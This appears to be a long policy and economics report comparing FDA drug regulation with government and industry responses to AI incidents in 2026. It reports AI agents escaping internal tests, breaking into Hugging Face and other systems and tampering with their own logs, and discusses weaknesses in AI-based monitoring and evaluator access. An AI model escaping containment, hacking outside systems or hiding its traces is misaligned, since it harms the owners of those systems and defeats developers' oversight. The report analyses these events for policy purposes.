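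In a 1990 article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, Thomas compared how FDA regulation affected American firms of different sizes, again using British firms to account for changes unrelated to the FDA. Regulation sharply reduced small firms' output of new drugs but had little effect on that of the largest firms. The largest firms gained overall, because each of their new drugs faced fewer competitors.

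A costly rule can be profitable for a large company, as an invented example shows. Patients spend $1 billion a year on ten new drugs, which sell equally well. A large company makes four of them and earns $400 million. A new rule adds $30 million to the cost of each drug, and small companies cut their launches from six to two, which leaves the large company with four of the six drugs. If total spending stays the same, it earns $667 million, or $547 million after paying for compliance. It gains as long as spending on new drugs falls by less than 22%.

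This is stronger evidence for consolidation than Europe's data law provided because the effect lasted for years, but it concerns new products. Grabowski and Vernon found that while fewer companies were introducing new drugs, the biggest companies' share of total drug sales changed little because companies kept selling older products. Market shares measured a year after the 1962 amendments would have shown almost no change. AI models go out of date much faster than drugs, so a similar fall in launches by small developers would affect sales sooner.

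Small firms can also suffer because they don't know what the regulator wants. In 1982, according to Asterisk, the young biotechnology company Genentech failed to ask whether the FDA would accept its planned measure of a drug's effect, and was shocked when the agency rejected the product. The FDA now meets companies regularly and publishes detailed guidance, which has probably reduced this disadvantage. Rules can also change later. After Congress renewed the fees for reviewing generic drugs in 2017, easier rules brought more manufacturers into the market and lowered prices, according to *Peltzman Revisited*.

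### What happened to companies that had done nothing wrong

New rules take years to affect competitors, but their share prices can fall the same day. In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Peltzman published an event study of drug recalls between 1974 and 1982 and a longer series of car recalls. They found that shareholders lost far more than it cost to collect and destroy the product, and that the shares of other drug companies fell too. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reanalysed the car recalls in 1988 and found much weaker effects, but they did not re-examine the drug results.

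Rivals' shares could fall because patients become afraid of medicines in general, or because investors expect stricter regulation. In 1994, David Dranove and Chris Olsen tried to separate these explanations by examining both sales and share prices after announcements that a drug was dangerous. Competitors' shares fell, but there was little sign that patients were avoiding other drugs. Dranove and Olsen concluded that investors mostly expected approvals to become tougher and more expensive.

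If that is right, the contagion effect depends on whether investors think a law is coming. Even a frightening failure would have a small effect if nobody expected it to change the rules. This explanation also complicates Thomas's result, because investors marked down an industry whose largest firms would later gain from regulation. Investors may have overlooked the benefit of fewer competitors, or the gain may have been too small or too distant to make up for the cost.

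In the Vioxx case, customers did react. Some patients at first switched to Vioxx's closest rival, Pfizer's Celebrex, which also relieved pain by blocking an enzyme called COX-2. In December 2004 researchers stopped giving Celebrex to patients in a cancer-prevention trial because it too seemed to raise the risk of heart trouble. Its sales fell from $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005, and Pfizer withdrew a related drug, Bextra, in April 2005.

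Pfizer's gain therefore lasted less than three months. The later Celebrex trial makes it hard to say how much of the loss came from Vioxx, but patients and doctors would probably have taken its result less seriously if Vioxx had not already made them suspicious of the whole class. Some of that suspicion was excessive. In 2016 a trial with more than 24,000 patients found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than two common older painkillers.

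### What the rules gave in return

Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who think drug regulation hasn't protected enough people to be worth having. They argue that the 1962 amendments would have done "little or nothing" to prevent thalidomide's harm and have led to deaths ever since by keeping good drugs from patients. In their 2024 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they add that the FDA learned about the birth defects at the same time as everyone else.

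Kelsey did stop thalidomide with powers the FDA already had. But the mothers of the American babies who were harmed had taken samples given out as part of supposed research, and the 1962 amendments also let the FDA control how companies tested drugs on people, a power that would have been directly relevant. Kelsey also succeeded by delaying a drug over weak evidence, which is what critics of slow approvals object to. Economists can estimate how many drugs are lost to such delays, but nobody can count the disasters the delays have prevented.

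Regulation can also increase sales. Suppose six of ten similar drugs are worth $100 to a patient and four are worth nothing. A patient who can't tell them apart will pay at most $60, so if each costs $70 to make, no company can sell them without a loss. If a regulator removes three of the useless ones, the average value rises to about $86, and companies can sell the rest at a profit. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) presents a formal model of how compulsory approval changes consumers' beliefs about the products on offer.

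There is evidence that approval has this effect. American doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions the FDA hasn't approved it to treat, so approval of a further use changes what doctors know more than what they are allowed to do. Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite, in *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, found that such approval raised the share of patients with the condition who took the drug by 4.1 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 10% to 14%. If outside approval did as much for an AI developer that hospitals and banks didn't yet trust, the extra sales could pay for a good deal of testing. Little-known developers would have the most to gain.

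That confidence depends on the regulator's own record, and when people stop trusting a regulator, all the companies it oversees suffer. In 2000, 61% of Americans thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective, according to Asterisk. By 2006, two years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, only 36% did.

### How AI differs from medicines

Massengill's medicine killed customers within days, and thalidomide caused birth defects that doctors had rarely seen. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common anyway, so hardly any patient could prove the drug caused theirs. That may be part of why Congress took three years to act. An AI failure could resemble either case. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, the victims would be obvious, but a model that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people could do more harm without any of them being able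 to testify that it had hurt them.

A drug is also a single product with a short list of uses. Inspectors could collect the elixir bottle by bottle, and a trial can test whether a painkiller relieves pain. But the same AI model may write letters, repair software and run a warehouse, and it may behave differently when a customer connects it to new tools. A regulator could approve a model for some uses, as the FDA does with drugs, but rules that applied only at the point of sale would have missed the July break-in, which happened inside the developer before the main model went on sale.

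By 1937 the FDA and its predecessor had spent 30 years inspecting factories and taking companies to court. Its officials knew where the old law failed because they had lost cases under it, and they supplied most of the ideas for the new one. American legislators had AI proposals to choose from in 2026, but no AI regulator with that kind of experience to defend them in committee. The labs had much of the relevant knowledge, but any law that relied on their advice could be criticised as regulatory capture.

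Approval delays, which small developers are least able to withstand, would also use up more of an AI model's commercial life than of a drug's. A six-month review would take up about 5% of the time on the market for a drug that sells for ten years, but half of it for an AI model that stays competitive for one. Regulators can work faster in an emergency. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine within a year of the virus's discovery, and *Peltzman Revisited* calculates that the benefits of this speed were unprecedented. But the FDA did so by making a few vaccines its overriding priority, and an AI regulator could hardly do the same for every new model.

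## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Unlike drugs, which need FDA approval, AI models can go on sale in the US without any American agency's approval. But the US government had already kept models off the market by other means before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### American controls before July

In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic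 brought them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare considers this a licensing system in practice.

The order is not binding, but the export controls were, and they applied to one company. Other developers can't easily tell how to avoid the same treatment, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). That uncertainty is probably worst for small developers, which may depend on a single model and have fewer people in Washington to ask.

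None of these measures was a response to the break-in. They would not have prevented it either, because the controls apply to releases and the agents escaped during an internal test. The White House (2026) had also proposed a national policy framework for AI, but Congress had not enacted it by 1 July.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had at least one relevant bill ready before July and introduced several more afterwards. None had become law by early December.

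| Sponsors | Introduced | Main provision | Whom it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | The Energy Department tests advanced models | Developers of the most powerful models |
| Lieu (D), Moran (R) | July 2026 | Homeland Security can order a shutdown or slowdown | The top AI firms |
| Warner (D) | By early September 2026 | Independent bodies vet companies that sell agents | Sellers of agents |
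| Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | September 2026 | A federal agency writes security standards for agents | Mainly federal contractors |
| Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | By 1 October 2026 | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Developers and operators |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were the quickest to respond. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, so they had probably drafted much of it earlier. The bill would give the federal government a power over AI developers similar to the one California used against Cruise. In July that power would have been useless at first, because officials can't order a company to stop its agents until somebody knows whose agents they are, and OpenAI took nine days to find out.

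The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, deals more directly with that problem. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards agency NIST would have a year to write standards for organisations that use agents. These would include a continuous inventory of every agent and logs that nobody can alter. Such logs would have mattered in July, since the agents had tried to interfere with theirs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and the bill would only push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. A startup seeking its first government customer may lack the staff that large contractors already have for this kind of paperwork.

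Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill predates the break-in by almost ten months. As introduced, it would bar a developer from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations unless it took part in the Energy Department's testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A year of fines at that minimum would total $365 million, which is under 4% of revenue for a $10 billion developer but more than three times the revenue of a $100 million one. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) lists the "adverse AI incidents" the programme would assess. They include loss of control and, more unusually, "a significant erosion" of economic competition, so testers might have to consider market concentration as a harm in itself.

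The two senators used the summer's incidents to press for a vote in September, writing to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several other bipartisan efforts at about the same time, including renewed support for the Frontier Act, a broad AI bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. These efforts followed public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is hard to credit the break-in alone. The break-in had happened two months earlier, and Congress had done little about it in August.

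Republican leaders objected. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump went further the next day, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Critics who suspect regulatory capture ask a similar question, but they usually argue that the rules would bankrupt other companies.

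The Congress elected on 3 November convenes in January. Any of these bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan committee on AI if they won back the House, which could keep the subject on the agenda. But no midterm result was likely to produce a binding federal law while Trump opposed one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers.

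### Liability and the courts

On 30 September, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He invited Altman, who declined to appear. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their products cause: "if you break it, you pay for it". His example was a recklessly designed agent that crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank.

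The bill that Hawley introduced with Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had said earlier that developers would be held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known and serious risk. The warnings that OpenAI received between May and July would help a victim prove recklessness, but a developer that had never looked for warning signs might be harder to hold liable.

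Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability to the senators, under which a victim does not have to prove that the company was at fault. He would apply it when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Even this rule might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody was injured and a website that hosts AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. Ohm thought existing negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might already apply to OpenAI, but only after "a lot of confusing case law".

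A lawsuit had begun to test those laws the day before. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI in a California court of breaking the state's law against unauthorised access to computers. The group sought no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. The case is difficult because the group was not the victim and because, as Ohm told the senators, hacking laws can require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target. If the group won, the order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would learn that a court was willing to treat an agent's break-in as the developer's own act.

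California also had a law for AI developers before the incidents began. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, and the largest developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the July incident met neither condition. A similar law in New York, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, is due to take effect in January 2027.

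In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Fifteen state attorneys general still wrote to OpenAI after the break-in. They can bring cases under ordinary consumer-protection law, which is much harder for the administration to challenge than an AI law.

### The White House accord

The main American response came on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies said they should set up:

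1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

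The accord creates no legal requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) points out that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. The accord's text says governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

The accord is easier to trace to the summer's incidents than most of the bills are. Its passage on hacking describes what models from at least four of the signatories had recently done, and six competitors would probably not have agreed to it in the spring. Unlike the June order, the accord also covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

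Trump told Semafor that "there should be tremendous self-regulation", and supporters of self-regulation made a commercial case for it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to give customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend" (Prokerala, *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). If they are right, developers have their own reasons to keep the promises. The argument would be stronger if buyers had punished OpenAI after July, but Ramp's payment records show little sign that they did.

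Other supporters cared more about China. At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Ernst's argument has less force against audits than against a pause, since the accord's signatories evidently thought they could accept audits.

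Speed is a better argument for the voluntary approach. The companies signed 70 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Even the law that followed thalidomide took 87 days, although a bill was already before Congress.

The case against the accord is that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, wanted outside involvement to ensure the commitments were "not just empty declarations". His concern has a precedent. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested, partly by independent experts, before releasing them, but the most serious incident of 2026 happened during a test.

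The accord's internal checks also depend on whether executives listen. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. They might have ignored a second internal team too. An auditor who reports to independent directors might have had more influence, because those directors can remove the executives.

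Even some signatories did not consider the accord sufficient. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Sacks, however, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Calling it a start implies that more rules would follow, but Sacks did not seem to think any were needed.

### What has followed the accord

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and part of its purpose was to prevent too much regulation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). By 15 October, it had adopted its charter (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).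 Counting from that date, the report is due in mid-February 2027.

The task force also told the labs to report incidents and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its language is stronger than the accord's, but the task force has no new legal powers.

The accord had set no dates, but the six companies agreed to some on 3 December, after a meeting with the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI among the six companies.

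| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Aim for independent directors to meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep every December promise before any outsider had examined a model. Companies need only "aim" for the board review. Still, outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor by a certain day, which they could not do with the September text. If one of the six misses a date, what happens next will be the first useful evidence.

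The companies could also face legal action under existing law if they break their public promises. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, which might include a developer that advertised an audit it never commissioned. Such a case seems unlikely under this administration, because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead a task force that exists partly to prevent overregulation, but a later administration could bring one.

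The government's ability to check the companies has come under pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report from 8 November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If developers and customers thought the centre's findings followed the president's wishes, a favourable result would do little to reassure them. The FDA had this problem when its reputation fell after Vioxx.

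### Europe's powers and the testing exemption

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and fine them. Legislators had set that date two years earlier, and it happened to fall 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had already said requests for information would become mandatory in August.

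The incidents led the European Commission to call a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. This panel of independent experts can also warn the Commission about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, such a warning can lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which obliges its developer to reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity.

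Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient. This is some evidence of what legal powers add, since American officials who found a company's answers inadequate could only have asked again.

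Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. The information comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The rules apply to every developer of such models, and Meta and Google had similar incidents, but the reported investigations would cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two had to spend months answering investigators, Google might gain a little.

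It is unclear whether the AI Act covers what happened. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that this excludes both companies' incidents, because they occurred during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act seems to mean planned trials outside a laboratory. Neither company intended to run such a trial, even though an agent did break into a real company. The Commission may have a stronger case if it focuses on models that were already on sale or about to be. That would be difficult with OpenAI, because the main model was never meant for release. Europe's binding law might therefore not cover the July break-in, although the American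 accord, which nobody can enforce, clearly covers that kind of test.

### Australia, Britain and China

Australia's own Medicare portal was breached in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Of all these governments' plans, Australia's are the easiest to attribute to a particular incident. OpenAI's delay in telling the authorities, who heard only in September, also gives the government a specific problem to fix. A duty to report promptly would fix it with little burden on small developers. The plans aren't binding yet, though, and a mid-sized country has limited power over a company that can do without its market.

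On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Without such a bill, the plan places no new legal duty on any developer.

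Disclosure and independent checks both became more prominent after the summer's break-ins, but Burnham's main warning was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which people had worried about long before July. The compact's prospects depend heavily on Washington. Sabin notes that at a G20 technology meeting in early September, US officials urged other members to take a hands-off approach to regulation. The accord might make agreement easier, because Britain could ask the United States to endorse steps that American companies have already promised to take.

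China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Much of this was already under way, as China has regulated public chatbots since 2023. That month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay is not government policy, but the American incidents fit its description.

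These statements weaken one argument against American rules, which is that China won't regulate AI. In the same September post that dismissed fears about AI, Trump wrote that China's president had just promised not to stand in AI's way. Chinese laws may prove loose or protect the party more than the public, but forecasters can no longer safely assume that only Western developers will face new rules.

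### What the measures would cost a small developer

So far, the measures in force have mostly applied to large companies. The accord covers six of them, and the stricter duties in the AI Act generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. But the European fines can take a larger share of a smaller developer's turnover. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €100 million in turnover could therefore pay up to 15% of that if it trained a large enough model, compared with up to 3% for a developer with €10 billion.

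Liability would spread the cost more evenly than audits. Suppose one in every 10 million agent tasks causes $20 million of damage. A developer with $10 billion in revenue whose agents carry out 100 million tasks a year should expect to pay $200 million a year, and one with $100 million in revenue and a million tasks should expect to pay $2 million, which is 2% of revenue in both cases. A mandatory $5 million audit would cost the large developer 0.05% of its revenue and the small one 5%.

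The small developer's position is worse than its average cost suggests, because it will usually have no incident, but a single one might cost a fifth of its annual revenue. It could insure against that if insurers were willing to cover it. If the damage exceeded the developer's assets, victims would not be fully compensated, and the threat of liability would give it less reason to be careful. This is a reason to combine liability with compulsory insurance, although that would bring back some of the fixed cost.

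The accord could also affect companies that never signed it. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they anticipated that governments might one day write the measures into law. If that happens, six of the industry's richest companies will have designed the rules for everyone else, including a requirement for independent directors, which many startups don't have. Some members of Congress seem to have noticed the risk. In September, Russell Fry and Suhas Subramanyam founded a caucus on small AI businesses, partly to give those businesses a say in any federal framework.

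## Whether rival developers slow down, exploit the gap or coordinate

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to check their own models and let outsiders check them. Their conduct since July gives some idea of how much such promises matter. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, searched old records and let outside evaluators in. They and their competitors also kept releasing new models.

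### Pauses for repairs

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after the summer's incidents. Anthropic temporarily stopped its high-risk evaluations and some of its reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026). It also strengthened its test environments, added programs that stop a model if it tries to escape, and set stricter requirements for outside testers.

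Both companies paused to repair their own failures, so these pauses don't show that a lab would slow down because of a rival's failure. A pause by a lab that hadn't had an incident would be better evidence, but there doesn't seem to have been one. No lab appears to have taken a model off the market because of the break-ins, either. Anthropic withdrew two models earlier, in June, on the government's orders.

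How much a pause helps also depends on the repairs made during it. OpenAI plans to rely partly on AI models that check other models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, had to use AI in much the same way because there were too many logs to read. Kahn reports that Greenblatt found the AI's analysis "often missing key details", and sometimes wrong or overconfident. Kahn thinks ordinary limits on what agents can access are a more sensible defence.

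### Searching the old logs

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records in several rounds. The company began with about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, staff noticed a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

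The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as serious as the first four.

The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months and came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outsider. This suggests that outside assessors can be useful even before they begin an assessment. The clean result from the larger search is less reassuring, since it depends on an AI reviewer of the kind Greenblatt found unreliable. A search can also cover only the records a company has kept, and Kahn notes that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity in July.

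Neither company had a legal deadline for most of this. The Next Web pointed out in September that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but not incidents like the wiki affair. OpenAI promised to publish its own disclosure framework within weeks.

### New models kept coming

*More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) found no sign of a slowdown by 25 September. That week, OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day, and SpaceXAI and the Chinese company Xiaomi also released models. Google then sped up. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google began those releases less than a month after the public learned of its own break-ins. Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone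 can download, on 1 December.

These dates show that the summer's pauses did not stop the launches, but they are weak evidence that developers took less care. A model released in September probably went through most of its training before the repairs, so any delay from the repairs might not appear until 2027. It would be stronger evidence of a race to the bottom if a developer had invoked its competitor clause or cited OpenAI's troubles as a reason to shorten its tests, but none seems to have done so.

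Few rival developers openly tried to profit from OpenAI's embarrassment. The companies that used the incidents most eagerly in their marketing sold security products. Hof links to several September launches, including a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Anthropic implicitly compared itself with OpenAI in July, when it stressed that its own incidents involved no coordination. But a lab that advertised itself as the safe alternative would have had to explain its own record, and four of the largest labs now had incidents on theirs. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), and not as a safer alternative to OpenAI's.

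The Chinese lab Moonshot gave up some capability for safety when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the model lost about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so others can train the model further and perhaps restore the lost capability. Still, no American rule required Moonshot to remove the material, and its decision is modest evidence against the claim that Chinese labs will always take the capability that Western labs give up.

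### Outsiders inside the labs

OpenAI's agents escaped long before the main model was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test, on a nearly finished model shortly before release, could not have caught the problem. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to do this testing inside the labs, but the timing of the July incident supports it.

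In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

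The agreements differ most in who controls what the public learns. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, although *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive ones. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects most of OpenAI's terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) details Transluce's own.

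| Host and assessor | Subject | Who publishes | What the host can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | METR | Certain sensitive information |
| OpenAI: Apollo | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR | Confidential information |
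| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They are not allowed to publish what they learn about that model, so if it behaved like the research model behind most of July's attack, the public would not find out from the report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the full version, which offers some protection if the committee is willing to act.

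Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a conclusion that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its findings, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

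Critics said that OpenAI had promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees it later fired. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to more of its staff. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise but welcomes the programme because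 nobody forced the company to start one.

Gyges (2026) criticizes Anthropic's arrangement with METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to people at the labs (which METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei's comparison to bank supervision makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

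However, METR's published work so far does not look like that of a captive reviewer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low in July. METR based that view mainly on the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

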